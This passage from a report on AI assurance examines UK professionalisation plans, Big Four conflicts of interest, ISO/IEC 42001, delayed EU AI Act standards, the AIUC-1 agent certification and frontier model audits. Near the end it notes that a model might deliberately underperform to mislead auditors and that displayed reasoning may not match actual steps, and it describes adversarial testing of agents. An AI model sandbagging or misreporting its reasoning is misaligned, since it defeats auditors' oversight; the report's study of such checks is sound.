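The 2024 study projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035, while DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecast £18.8 billion if the barriers to adopting AI were removed. Both estimates were still in use in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* repeats the £18.8 billion figure and quotes a trade association director who expected the market to grow six-fold.

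In the 2024 study's focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants deciding whom to trust looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certification mark, and did not always want to know how the assurance worked. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that a Big Four name could be worth more to a client than a better test from an unknown specialist.

### Britain's plan for a profession

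The 2025 roadmap says the quality of AI assurance in Britain is unclear. Some certificates for practitioners exist, but none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, and chose to start with individuals. Standards for AI audits were still developing, and DSIT feared that certifying methods would imply a consensus that did not exist. It also pointed to the time and cost of Common Criteria evaluations as a warning.

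A consortium began work in June 2026, initially for one year. It is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills practitioners need and map the information they need from clients. A professional certificate could follow, probably for AI auditors first, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The government separately promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

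The consortium's eight founding members include no accountancy firm or professional accountancy body. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and the other founders include UKAS, the standards body BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. TechUK, a technology trade association, runs an industry advisory group.

A code of ethics and a list of skills will help a buyer judge who is competent, but they will not determine what an audit tests. The government's caution about certifying methods is reasonable because there is so little agreement on them. But until better standards exist, practitioners and their clients will continue to choose the criteria.

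### What practitioners say about incentives

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body and member of the consortium, had made a case for a profession the year before. With the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, it interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, model evaluation, technical standards or training. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports that the interviewees agreed on the purpose of assurance and on the need for technical, legal and risk management knowledge, but not on which activities counted as assurance. They wanted common standards and certificates for practitioners, though several thought their own organisation should write the standards or award the certificates.

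Most interviewees expected the AI assurance profession to develop mainly through regulation and market demand. Regulation seemed unreliable because governments were loosening their AI rules. Companies also had commercial reasons to buy assurance, which might help them win customers, reassure investors or reduce their legal risk. One interviewee said that AI systems performed better after audits, but gave no measurements.

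Groves and colleagues use car safety to show how a market could work. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, tested it and let competitors use the design, which the industry adopted. But Britain also required manufacturers to fit belts from 1965 and drivers to wear them from 1983, so the example supports a combination of market pressure and law. As a counterexample, the report cites Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that made diesel emissions look lower during official tests.

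According to the report, market forces alone will probably not be enough. Demand for outside assurance has lagged behind supply, and priorities can change with the economy. Two interviewees thought companies had too little reason to buy assurance without regulation and legal liability. Even strong demand would not guarantee thorough audits, as the market for cheap SOC 2 reports suggests. Some interviewees thought a weak standard was a useful start, while others feared it would turn assurance into symbolic compliance.

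Regulation can also concentrate the market. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to pay for independent audits. One interviewee, who worked in AI auditing, thought the requirements were so demanding that only huge firms could meet them. The interviewee asked, "Are they trying to hand off a market to the Big 4", and said this was "pretty much" what had happened. Although this is a competitor's view, the problem is plausible, because a small specialist may know more about recommendation algorithms than an accountancy firm does and still lack the staff to audit a global platform.

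### How private firms can set the norms

A firm can influence what other people test without legal authority, for example by supplying the template. PwC says its proprietary frameworks and tools have "helped define the standard for AI governance", and Deloitte builds its services around its own Trustworthy AI framework. Deloitte also works with technology suppliers to put controls into their AI products from the start. If thousands of companies buy such a product, they may all adopt the same controls without comparing alternatives.

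Templates can also come from the wider profession. Deloitte's *COSO AI framework* promotes COSO's guidance on controls over generative AI. COSO is a group of five American accounting and finance associations, including the AICPA, and it also wrote the general control framework behind about half of the SOC 2 security criteria. Its AI guidance could follow the same path, starting as advice for managers and later becoming criteria that auditors test against.

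Firms' staff can also help write formal standards. PwC says it has contributed to standard-setting, and Deloitte says it continues to work with standard setters and regulators, but neither announcement names the committees or the proposals the firm supported. IDW PS 861 is a clearer case because the profession that wrote it also sells the audits. Outside accountancy, BSI publishes standards, sells tests of algorithms and data, and is helping to define the skills of Britain's future AI auditors.

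Training spreads audit methods from one employer to another. BABL AI, which audits hiring tools, and ForHumanity, a non-profit, both train and certify AI auditors through their own programmes. Someone who learns auditing on one of these courses will probably look for the same evidence in later jobs. The ICAEW held its first conference on AI assurance in May 2025, while the large firms were trying to shape the field before start-ups did.

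Audit norms may spread most directly through purchasing. An interviewee at a multinational consultancy told Groves and colleagues that the consultancy had asked a smaller company it worked with to go through a demanding certification process. The certificate then helped the smaller company do business with the consultancy's competitors too. TechUK reports that purchasing departments are starting to put AI governance into contracts, and that investors and insurers are asking for evidence of assurance. Many of these buyers take advice from the same firms that sell the assurance.

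These examples show that the firms have opportunities to set norms, but not that they have used those opportunities to weaken the criteria. Large firms see many clients and can learn which controls fail, so their templates might be better than what a single company would write. To find out, an outsider would need to compare the templates with actual AI failures, which is difficult while the templates are proprietary and the reports are private.

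### Advising and assuring the same client

If a firm designs a client's procedure for checking its chatbot and later gives an opinion on that procedure, it is reviewing its own work. To report a flaw, it would have to admit its own mistake. It might also go easy on a client that could buy more advice. Deloitte sells both advice and assurance on AI, and its *Specialized Assurance* page lists both "independent attestation" and "readiness services" for emerging subjects.

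The accounting profession's international ethics code bars a firm from making management decisions about anything it will examine. American law is stricter for a listed company's financial auditor, which generally may not design the company's financial systems or run its internal audit. Deloitte offers to redesign controls where AI affects financial reporting and to help with internal audit, so it would have to sell much of that work to companies whose accounts it does not audit.

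The rules allow some readiness work, in which a firm points out gaps, lets the company's managers decide how to fill them, and then examines the result. The managers remain responsible, but they are likely to follow the firm's suggestions, which the firm is then unlikely to find inadequate. The rules also protect less well when a firm advises one company and assures another against the same template. The firm has no direct conflict over the second company's controls, but it still has an interest in defending its template.

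Independence rules for assurance do not apply if a firm provides only advice, though outsiders may still mistake that advice for assurance. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. The British government calls an outside provider "third-party" even if the client pays it, while *Going pro?* calls a provider under contract to the client "second-party". By the latter definition, nearly every report the Big Four sell is second-party.

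The firms and their professional bodies reply that they bring liability, discipline and scale. Scale is their strongest argument. PwC has more than 370,000 people in 149 countries and Deloitte has about 470,000, so either could put technical, legal and audit staff on the same engagement. However, Deloitte says it serves nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A company that already uses one of the Big Four as its auditor and another for AI advice has only two left without an obvious conflict, and those two may have worked for it too.

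A large firm has more to lose from a careless opinion than a start-up does, and is more likely to be able to pay damages. But as Morgan's comments show, the risk of liability also gives the firm a reason to offer a narrower opinion on controls instead of one on the model. Training, quality reviews and the threat of losing a licence are meant to keep firms disciplined, but they did not prevent PwC's clean assessment of Facebook, or the failures that led Mozilla to reject audits from EY's Hong Kong office.

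American listed companies must disclose how much they pay their financial auditor for other services, but they have no comparable duty to disclose what else an AI assurance provider has sold them, unless it also audits their accounts. A customer will usually have to ask whether the firm that signed an AI assurance report also designed the controls it covers.

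## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the EU AI Act's late standards

An AI company can seek a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 instead of an accountancy firm's report. Two international standards bodies published 42001, a management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. The European Union was then preparing official standards to accompany the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. They were due before the act's main requirements applied, but most are still unfinished, and 42001 has been available throughout the delay.

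### How the AI Act was meant to work

The act's most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or identifies people by their faces. Under Articles 9 to 15, a company that sells a program for ranking job applications must manage the program's risks, use suitable data, keep logs and technical documentation, give employers clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. The act gives no figure for appropriate accuracy. Article 17 also requires the company to run a quality management system.

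Harmonised standards were meant to supply such details. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations of national standards bodies, write them, and the European Commission reviews each one before citing it in the Official Journal. A system that complies with a cited standard is then presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers.

Before selling a high-risk system, the company that provides it has to show that it meets the requirements. Who does the checking depends on the type of system:

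| High-risk system | Who checks it | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under those rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

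Article 43 of the act leaves the assessment of hiring and education systems to their providers. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) instead states that notified bodies, which are outside assessors designated by member states, will evaluate these systems through external audits. Under Article 43, the company in the example would check its own quality management system and technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the program in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the program first, although national authorities can investigate later.

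When a notified body is necessary, the provider normally chooses and pays it. A 2026 amendment changes this for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for any compulsory outside check of these systems, and the Commission delegates the work to a notified body. The provider still pays, but the Commission can withdraw the delegation from a body that does the work badly, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

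### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

Part of the difficulty was the quality of the drafts. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The European Commission described the review a year later in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the review checklist, standards needed wording that left no room for arbitrary choices and tests that others could reproduce. These requirements are reasonable for a standard with legal effect, but they are hard to meet when researchers still disagree about how to test AI systems.

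The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" to replace missing standards. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the standards. National members and other interested parties would still comment on each draft, but a draft with a positive result could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said any comments on such a draft would wait for the next version. The measure saves time by allowing a standard to be published before known objections are resolved.

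The first standard written for the act, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The others were still in development that month. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging had gone out for comment in May. iTeh Standards lists planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard (*prEN 18229-1*). EN 18286 was cited three months after its adoption. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the first high-risk rules start.

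These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

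The Omnibus also reduces the need for the missing cybersecurity standard. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's conditions counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. Its structure resembles that of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, with seven clauses of requirements:

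- Clause 4: decide which parts of the organisation and which AI activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5: adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.
- Clause 6: set objectives, assess risks, choose how to treat them, and plan how to assess the effects of AI systems on people and society.
- Clause 7: provide the necessary staff, training and documents.
- Clause 8: carry out the plans, including the risk and impact assessments.
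- Clause 9: monitor the results, run internal audits and have senior management review the system.
- Clause 10: correct failures and keep improving.

An annex lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the AI system life cycle, information for users, and supplier relations. The organisation compares the list with its own risks and writes a "statement of applicability" that names the controls it needs and justifies any it leaves out.

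Many controls require the organisation to make a decision but do not prescribe what it should decide. One requires it to define how it will verify and validate an AI system, and by what criteria. The company with the hiring program might decide to test it for bias every three months and investigate whenever one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. A competitor could choose yearly tests and a 60% threshold. An auditor might question the competitor's choices, but the standard sets no minimum figure to enforce.

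Certification takes two stages. In the first, the certification body reads documents such as the scope, the risk assessments and the statement of applicability to decide whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, auditors interview staff and sample records to see whether the management system works in practice. They might ask for the last four bias tests and evidence that somebody acted on a bad result, but they do not have to run the program themselves. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

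Certification bodies had no AI standard of their own until July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. It adds requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, for example on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit should take. An accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent to audit against 42001. Better auditors should be more likely to notice a poor risk assessment, but 42006 does not add any performance tests to 42001.

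Some of the best-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024, and the AI developer Anthropic did so in January 2025. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their products.

Amazon's first certificate covered four services: Bedrock, a platform for using AI models from several companies; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. It did not cover Rekognition, Amazon's image and face analysis service. Because the certificate was for Amazon's management system, it could not show how other companies had trained the models they offered through Bedrock. A customer who knew only that Amazon was "ISO 42001 certified" would not have known about either limit.

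### Why a certificate does not establish conformity

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the act's requirement for a quality management system, the part of the law the standard most resembles. It ruled the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation usually considers in relation to its own objectives. The act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights. For the company with the hiring program, losing a large customer is a risk under ISO's definition but not under the act's. The two approaches overlap, since 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society. But under 42001 the organisation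 pursues its own AI policy, whereas the quality management system under Article 17 exists to ensure compliance with the law.

A 42001 certificate also differs from conformity with the act in that it applies to an organisation and covers the scope that organisation chose, whereas conformity applies to a particular AI system. The system's provider cannot omit a legal requirement by explaining why it seems unnecessary. A company could hold a valid certificate for its customer service chatbot and have done nothing about its hiring program.

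CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote EN 18286 specifically for the act. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the standard's title means compliance. But EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17. A company that follows it still has to show that its hiring program meets the requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight, for which no cited standard yet exists. Without such standards, a company selling face recognition could not yet use harmonised standards to avoid assessment by a notified body.

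Sellers of standards have sometimes overstated the standards' legal effect. On 23 July 2026 the British standards body BSI announced, in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, that EN 18286 provided a "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard provided no such presumption until the Commission cited it 12 weeks later, and then only for one article of the Act.

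### Is an early, imperfect standard useful?

Some vendors have presented 42001 as a standard to use until the act's own standards are ready. Standard Intelligence's *Harmonised standards* (2026), a compliance guide, lists it first among international standards that offer "a credible framework for demonstrating compliance" during the wait. The guide also tells readers to watch for the official standards, so it treats 42001 as a temporary measure and not a full replacement. Microsoft has asked some of its AI suppliers for a 42001 certificate. This shows that a large customer values the certificate as evidence of good management, but not that buyers confuse it with conformity with the act.

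The best argument for adopting 42001 early is that auditors need something to examine. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional, and that missing records of data and testing seriously hinder audits. A company that has kept such records for two years will be better prepared for the AI Act, or any other serious inspection, than one that starts in 2027. Certification bodies have also had time to train auditors.

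ISO/IEC 42001 can also serve as a base for later rules. BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) says companies that already use 42001 can use a mapping between their management system and the act's obligations. BSI sells both standards, but the advice is plausible because much of the work, such as assigning responsibilities and running internal audits, should carry over.

The claim that 42001 provides a shared vocabulary is weaker. Engineers, managers and auditors in different countries can now use the same terms, but European law defines "risk", the most important one, differently. A company that trained its staff on the ISO definition may have to retrain them.

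Critics of management-system standards worry that companies will put their effort into paperwork. An AI company's impact assessments could go unused, like the design documents for Orange Book evaluations. In its checklist for harmonised standards, the Commission shows a similar concern by preferring requirements on a product's design and properties to requirements on a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 is an exception because the law requires a management system.

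No known published study compares the AI systems of certified and uncertified companies, so the size of either effect is uncertain. The earlier finding that better-managed software projects had fewer defects gives some reason to expect a benefit, at least where companies do change how they work.

### Who writes the European standards

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, the committee had published 18 standards and related documents and was developing another 35. Several of these are technical reports that carry no legal presumption.

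Membership data are poor because the committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members for a January 2025 report and counted 55% as coming from companies or consultancies. But according to the Commission, a questionnaire that the committee launched that March showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

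Both counts could be accurate. They may have covered different people, and someone listed as an independent consultant in one could be listed as a corporate representative in the other. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients, which would help settle the question. Neither count measures influence, which also depends on who has time to attend meetings and write drafts.

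The Commission argues that industry's role is reasonable because companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. Other groups also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. A trade union confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But such organisations have no vote and fewer resources than large companies, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article on the campaign group's findings.

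Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in early 2026. They advised on the law but did not draft the standards. Outsiders can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but they cannot normally read the minutes or working papers that would show who proposed or removed a requirement. The Commission says publishing this material would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests, and that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

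Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's highest court had recognised a public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, though she cannot force it to comply (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

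## AIUC-1: a private standard for AI agents tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025, while European committees were still drafting standards for the AI Act. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, such as sending e-mails or paying bills, with little supervision. No law requires an AIUC-1 certificate, but by the end of October 2026 a Big Four firm had obtained one and the AICPA was offering the standard together with SOC 2.

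AIUC's co-founders include Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who was the first product hire at the AI developer Anthropic. Early investors included the venture fund NFDG and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that AIUC raised $40 million.

AIUC writes AIUC-1, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. For ISO/IEC 42001, separate organisations write the standard, handle accreditation and issue certificates.

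### What the standard requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent a copy of the standard to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That version has 51 requirements under six principles.

| Principle | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
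| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example replaces its refund chatbot with an agent that can pay refunds itself, a case similar to one AIUC gave the FSB. The shop would show its auditor that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that payments have limits, and that the system records each payment. A tester would then try to make the agent pay a refund it should refuse. The shop could also have an employee approve sensitive payments, but that control is supplemental.

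AIUC-1 comes closer to testing a product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Six of its requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to manipulation, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's intended scope, risks specific to the customer, hallucinations, and unauthorised use of tools. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, praises AIUC-1 for building on existing standards and adding controls for agents where those standards have none.

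AIUC also advised the FSB that banks should rely on records of an agent's inputs, actions and approvals, and treat the model's account of its reasoning as unverified. This is sensible because a model's displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took, so an auditor who relied on it could reach the wrong conclusion about why a payment went through.

Other parts of the standard are less demanding. The requirements to flag high-risk outputs for human review and to let people intervene in real time are optional. The requirement on hallucination tests, as worded, specifies how often outsiders must test the agent but sets no limit on wrong answers. A company can therefore meet it without reaching a particular score, as with New York City's bias audits.

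AIUC revises the standard every quarter and publishes a log of the changes. Early in 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond quickly to new kinds of attack, but certificates issued six months apart may rest on different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which version each auditor used.

### The path to a certificate

A company that wants a certificate goes through five steps:

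1. It chooses the agent and the boundaries of the audit. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company has considerable freedom here. AIUC did propose a definition to the FSB for the board's own glossary.
2. It hires an auditor from AIUC's accredited list. The auditor reviews policies and also examines the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an American accountancy firm that does this work.
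3. AIUC tests the agent with adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make it misbehave.
4. The auditor's report goes to AIUC, which reviews the evidence and issues the certificate. The company receives the report and the test results as well.
5. AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and the company goes through a new assessment each year.

Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which model version, tools and data the audit covered. A software company's certificate may not apply to the way a customer has set up the agent. AIUC likewise says in its filing that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured and controlled the agent properly.

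### What the test counts measure

Published test counts vary widely. Schellman (2026), the first firm to audit against the standard, and Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, both refer to "thousands" of adversarial scenarios. *AIUC-1*, an unsigned wiki at ai-era.pages.dev, gives more than 2,000 for UiPath, an automation software company. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 technical tests of its own agent.

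These counts measure how many times testers tried to make an agent fail, but not how often they succeeded, how serious the failures were, or how much the tests differed. A tester can produce hundreds of prompts by rewording a single attack. KPMG's announcement gives no failure rate, so readers cannot tell whether its agent passed every test or failed 50 and was then fixed.

Even a perfect score would leave some uncertainty. If an agent passes *n* independent tests that are typical of its work, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 900 tests, that limit is about 0.33%, or 33 failures per 10,000 requests. The agent might do better in ordinary use, because adversarial tests are deliberately difficult. But an attacker can study the agent and keep trying new methods, so a fixed set of tests cannot put a reliable limit on the risk of attack.

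### Adoption in 2026

AIUC accredited its first auditor, Schellman, on 3 February 2026. Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, already called AIUC-1 "the reference standard for AI agents".

UiPath received a certificate in March, according to the wiki, and Fieldguide received one on 6 May. By late August the certified companies also included Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. The voice software company ElevenLabs has obtained a certificate and also contributed to the standard.

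KPMG's American firm announced its certificate on 27 August. It covers aIQ Capture, an AI platform that KPMG developed, but not the firm's other AI systems or its audits. KPMG also said it would join the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group of corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. Dattani said the certificate was "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". If KPMG starts selling audits against AIUC-1, it will be a certificate holder, a contributor to the criteria and an auditor at the same time.

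The consortium grew from more than 60 security leaders in February to more than 250 in August, but these figures do not show how many members' companies require suppliers to have a certificate. Most of the public evidence of adoption comes from companies that sell agents or audits. AIUC-1 will have much more force if large buyers start refusing to sign contracts without it, as they did with SOC 2.

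AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The Cloud Security Alliance has also added AIUC-1 certificates to its STAR registry. BSI, the British standards body, sells an audit of operational controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. In November, Sensiba (2026) announced that it had moved from provisional to full accreditation, and BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, announced its certification (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

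AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, though a buyer who sees these names could reasonably assume that an official body supervises the standard. Schellman also holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, an American accreditation body, but that accreditation does not cover its AIUC-1 work.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint "assurance certification" on 19 October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

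The name joins two terms that both organisations had kept apart. The AICPA does not regard SOC 2 as a certification, and AIUC had told the FSB in July not to treat certification as synonymous with assurance. The distinction affects who answers for the AIUC-1 part. The phrase "assurance certification" could describe either of two arrangements:

- The CPA firm's opinion covers AIUC-1 as additional criteria, much as a SOC 2 examination can cover the Cloud Security Alliance's list of controls. The firm then answers for both conclusions under the attestation standards.
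- The buyer receives a SOC 2 report and a separate AIUC certificate. The CPA firm then answers for the SOC 2 opinion, and AIUC for the decision to certify.

In the first arrangement, the CPA firm would need to be satisfied that AIUC-1 is suitable as criteria. The joint offering does not in itself make AIUC a designated body whose criteria the AICPA accepts automatically, so the firm might have to apply the usual tests. Measurability could be the hardest test to meet, because two practitioners might see the same few wrong answers and disagree on whether the company had met the requirement to "prevent hallucinated outputs".

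Ten days after the announcement, the AICPA published a draft update of the Trust Services Criteria and invited comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). If the final version includes the AI material KPMG expects, the accounting profession will have its own AI criteria as well as a commercial interest in AIUC's.

### Objections to AIUC's combined roles

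Zeltser considers AIUC's mix of roles the most consequential question about the standard, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC has a reason to keep the tests passable, because it gets more business when it issues more certificates. The auditors depend on AIUC for accreditation and on the companies they audit for repeat work, so they have little to gain from criticising either. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took fees from the companies they rated and some ratings were inflated.

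In its filing, AIUC acknowledged a commercial interest and advised the FSB that certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgement. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could cause "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 too, because AIUC runs the recurring tests itself. If its scenarios omit a type of attack, the tests will probably miss that weakness in every certified agent.

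The founders answer the charge of conflict of interest mainly by pointing to insurance. They argue that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents, so lenient certification would cost it money.

### Does insurance lead to good criteria?

This is a better incentive than most certifiers have had. TRUSTe collected a fee whether or not a member misused its visitors' data, whereas an insurer pays when a customer it misjudged causes a loss. There is a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which American fire insurers backed. It began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, and its standards became widely accepted. Neely goes further, writing that "the premium becomes the audit" and that nobody will be able to deploy an agent that insurers refuse to cover.

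The argument works only if AIUC bears a substantial part of the losses. Insurance start-ups often design and sell policies for a larger insurer, which pays most of the claims while the start-up earns a commission. AIUC's statement of interest to the FSB does not mention insurance. Its announcements with Schellman and KPMG mention that it provides insurance, but not which company pays the claims. If another insurer pays them, AIUC could still lose its commission or its partner after a bad year, but that is a weaker penalty than paying for the losses itself.

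AIUC risks a claim on a certified agent only if the company that holds the certificate has also bought AIUC's insurance. If the agent is uninsured or covered by another insurer, AIUC's incentives are much like TRUSTe's, apart from the possible damage to its reputation. KPMG's announcement does not mention a policy for aIQ Capture.

An insurer can also protect itself without improving the criteria. If agents often paid refunds to fraudsters, AIUC could make the tests harder, or it could instead raise the premium, cap the payout or exclude such payments from cover. An exclusion would remove much of its financial reason to improve the tests, so Neely's advice to ask what the underwriter excluded is useful even to a buyer who only wants to judge the certificate.

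Good criteria also depend on data about losses. Fire insurers could learn from many claims on similar buildings, but comparable data on AI agents is harder to collect because companies replace the underlying models every few months and lawsuits can take years. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Insurance moves* that one in five policyholders has already filed an AI-related claim. But to learn which controls would have prevented those claims, an insurer would need to compare losses on similar agents with and without a given control, and AIUC is not known to have published one. Until it has enough claims, its criteria rest mainly on expert judgement and known incidents, like those of certifiers that sell no insurance.

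The insurance argument is weakest for harm to people outside the contract. Liability insurance pays them only if the insured company is legally responsible and somebody makes a claim. If the shop's agent wrongly refused $30 refunds to 10,000 customers, the customers would lose $300,000 in total, but few would sue over $30. The insurer might pay nothing and so have no financial reason to require a better test.

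Very large losses cause a different problem, because insurers pay only up to a policy's limit. Neely gives the example of a $20 coding agent that causes $200 million of damage. Under a policy with a $10 million limit, the insurer would pay at most 5% of that, and would pay no more if the damage were ten times greater. AIUC-1's two requirements on society concern misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, where the damage could far exceed any policy and fall mostly on strangers. Both allow a company to "implement or document" its guardrails, so documents alone may satisfy them.

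## Frontier AI developers: proposals for outside audits

An AIUC-1 certificate covers an AI agent, but many agents run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The online shop's auditor can check whether its refund agent respects payment limits, but not how the model's developer trained the model or how well it protects the model from theft. Companies that build the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model.

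Auditing a developer is harder than certifying a product, partly because much of the evidence is confidential. A developer may use a model internally without releasing it, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. An outsider who tests only the public product will miss both. Some details are also dangerous to publish, such as how a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

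The methods for testing AI models are also unsettled. A model might deliberately perform below its ability, which would lead an auditor to underestimate it. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Few organisations combine expertise in AI evaluation, security and governance, so several might have to audit a developer together.

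### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes these audits. The 47 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models. Others work for AIUC and for UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. None lists a frontier developer or an accountancy firm as an affiliation. Several of their employers could gain work from the proposal. According to the paper, not all of its authors endorse every claim.

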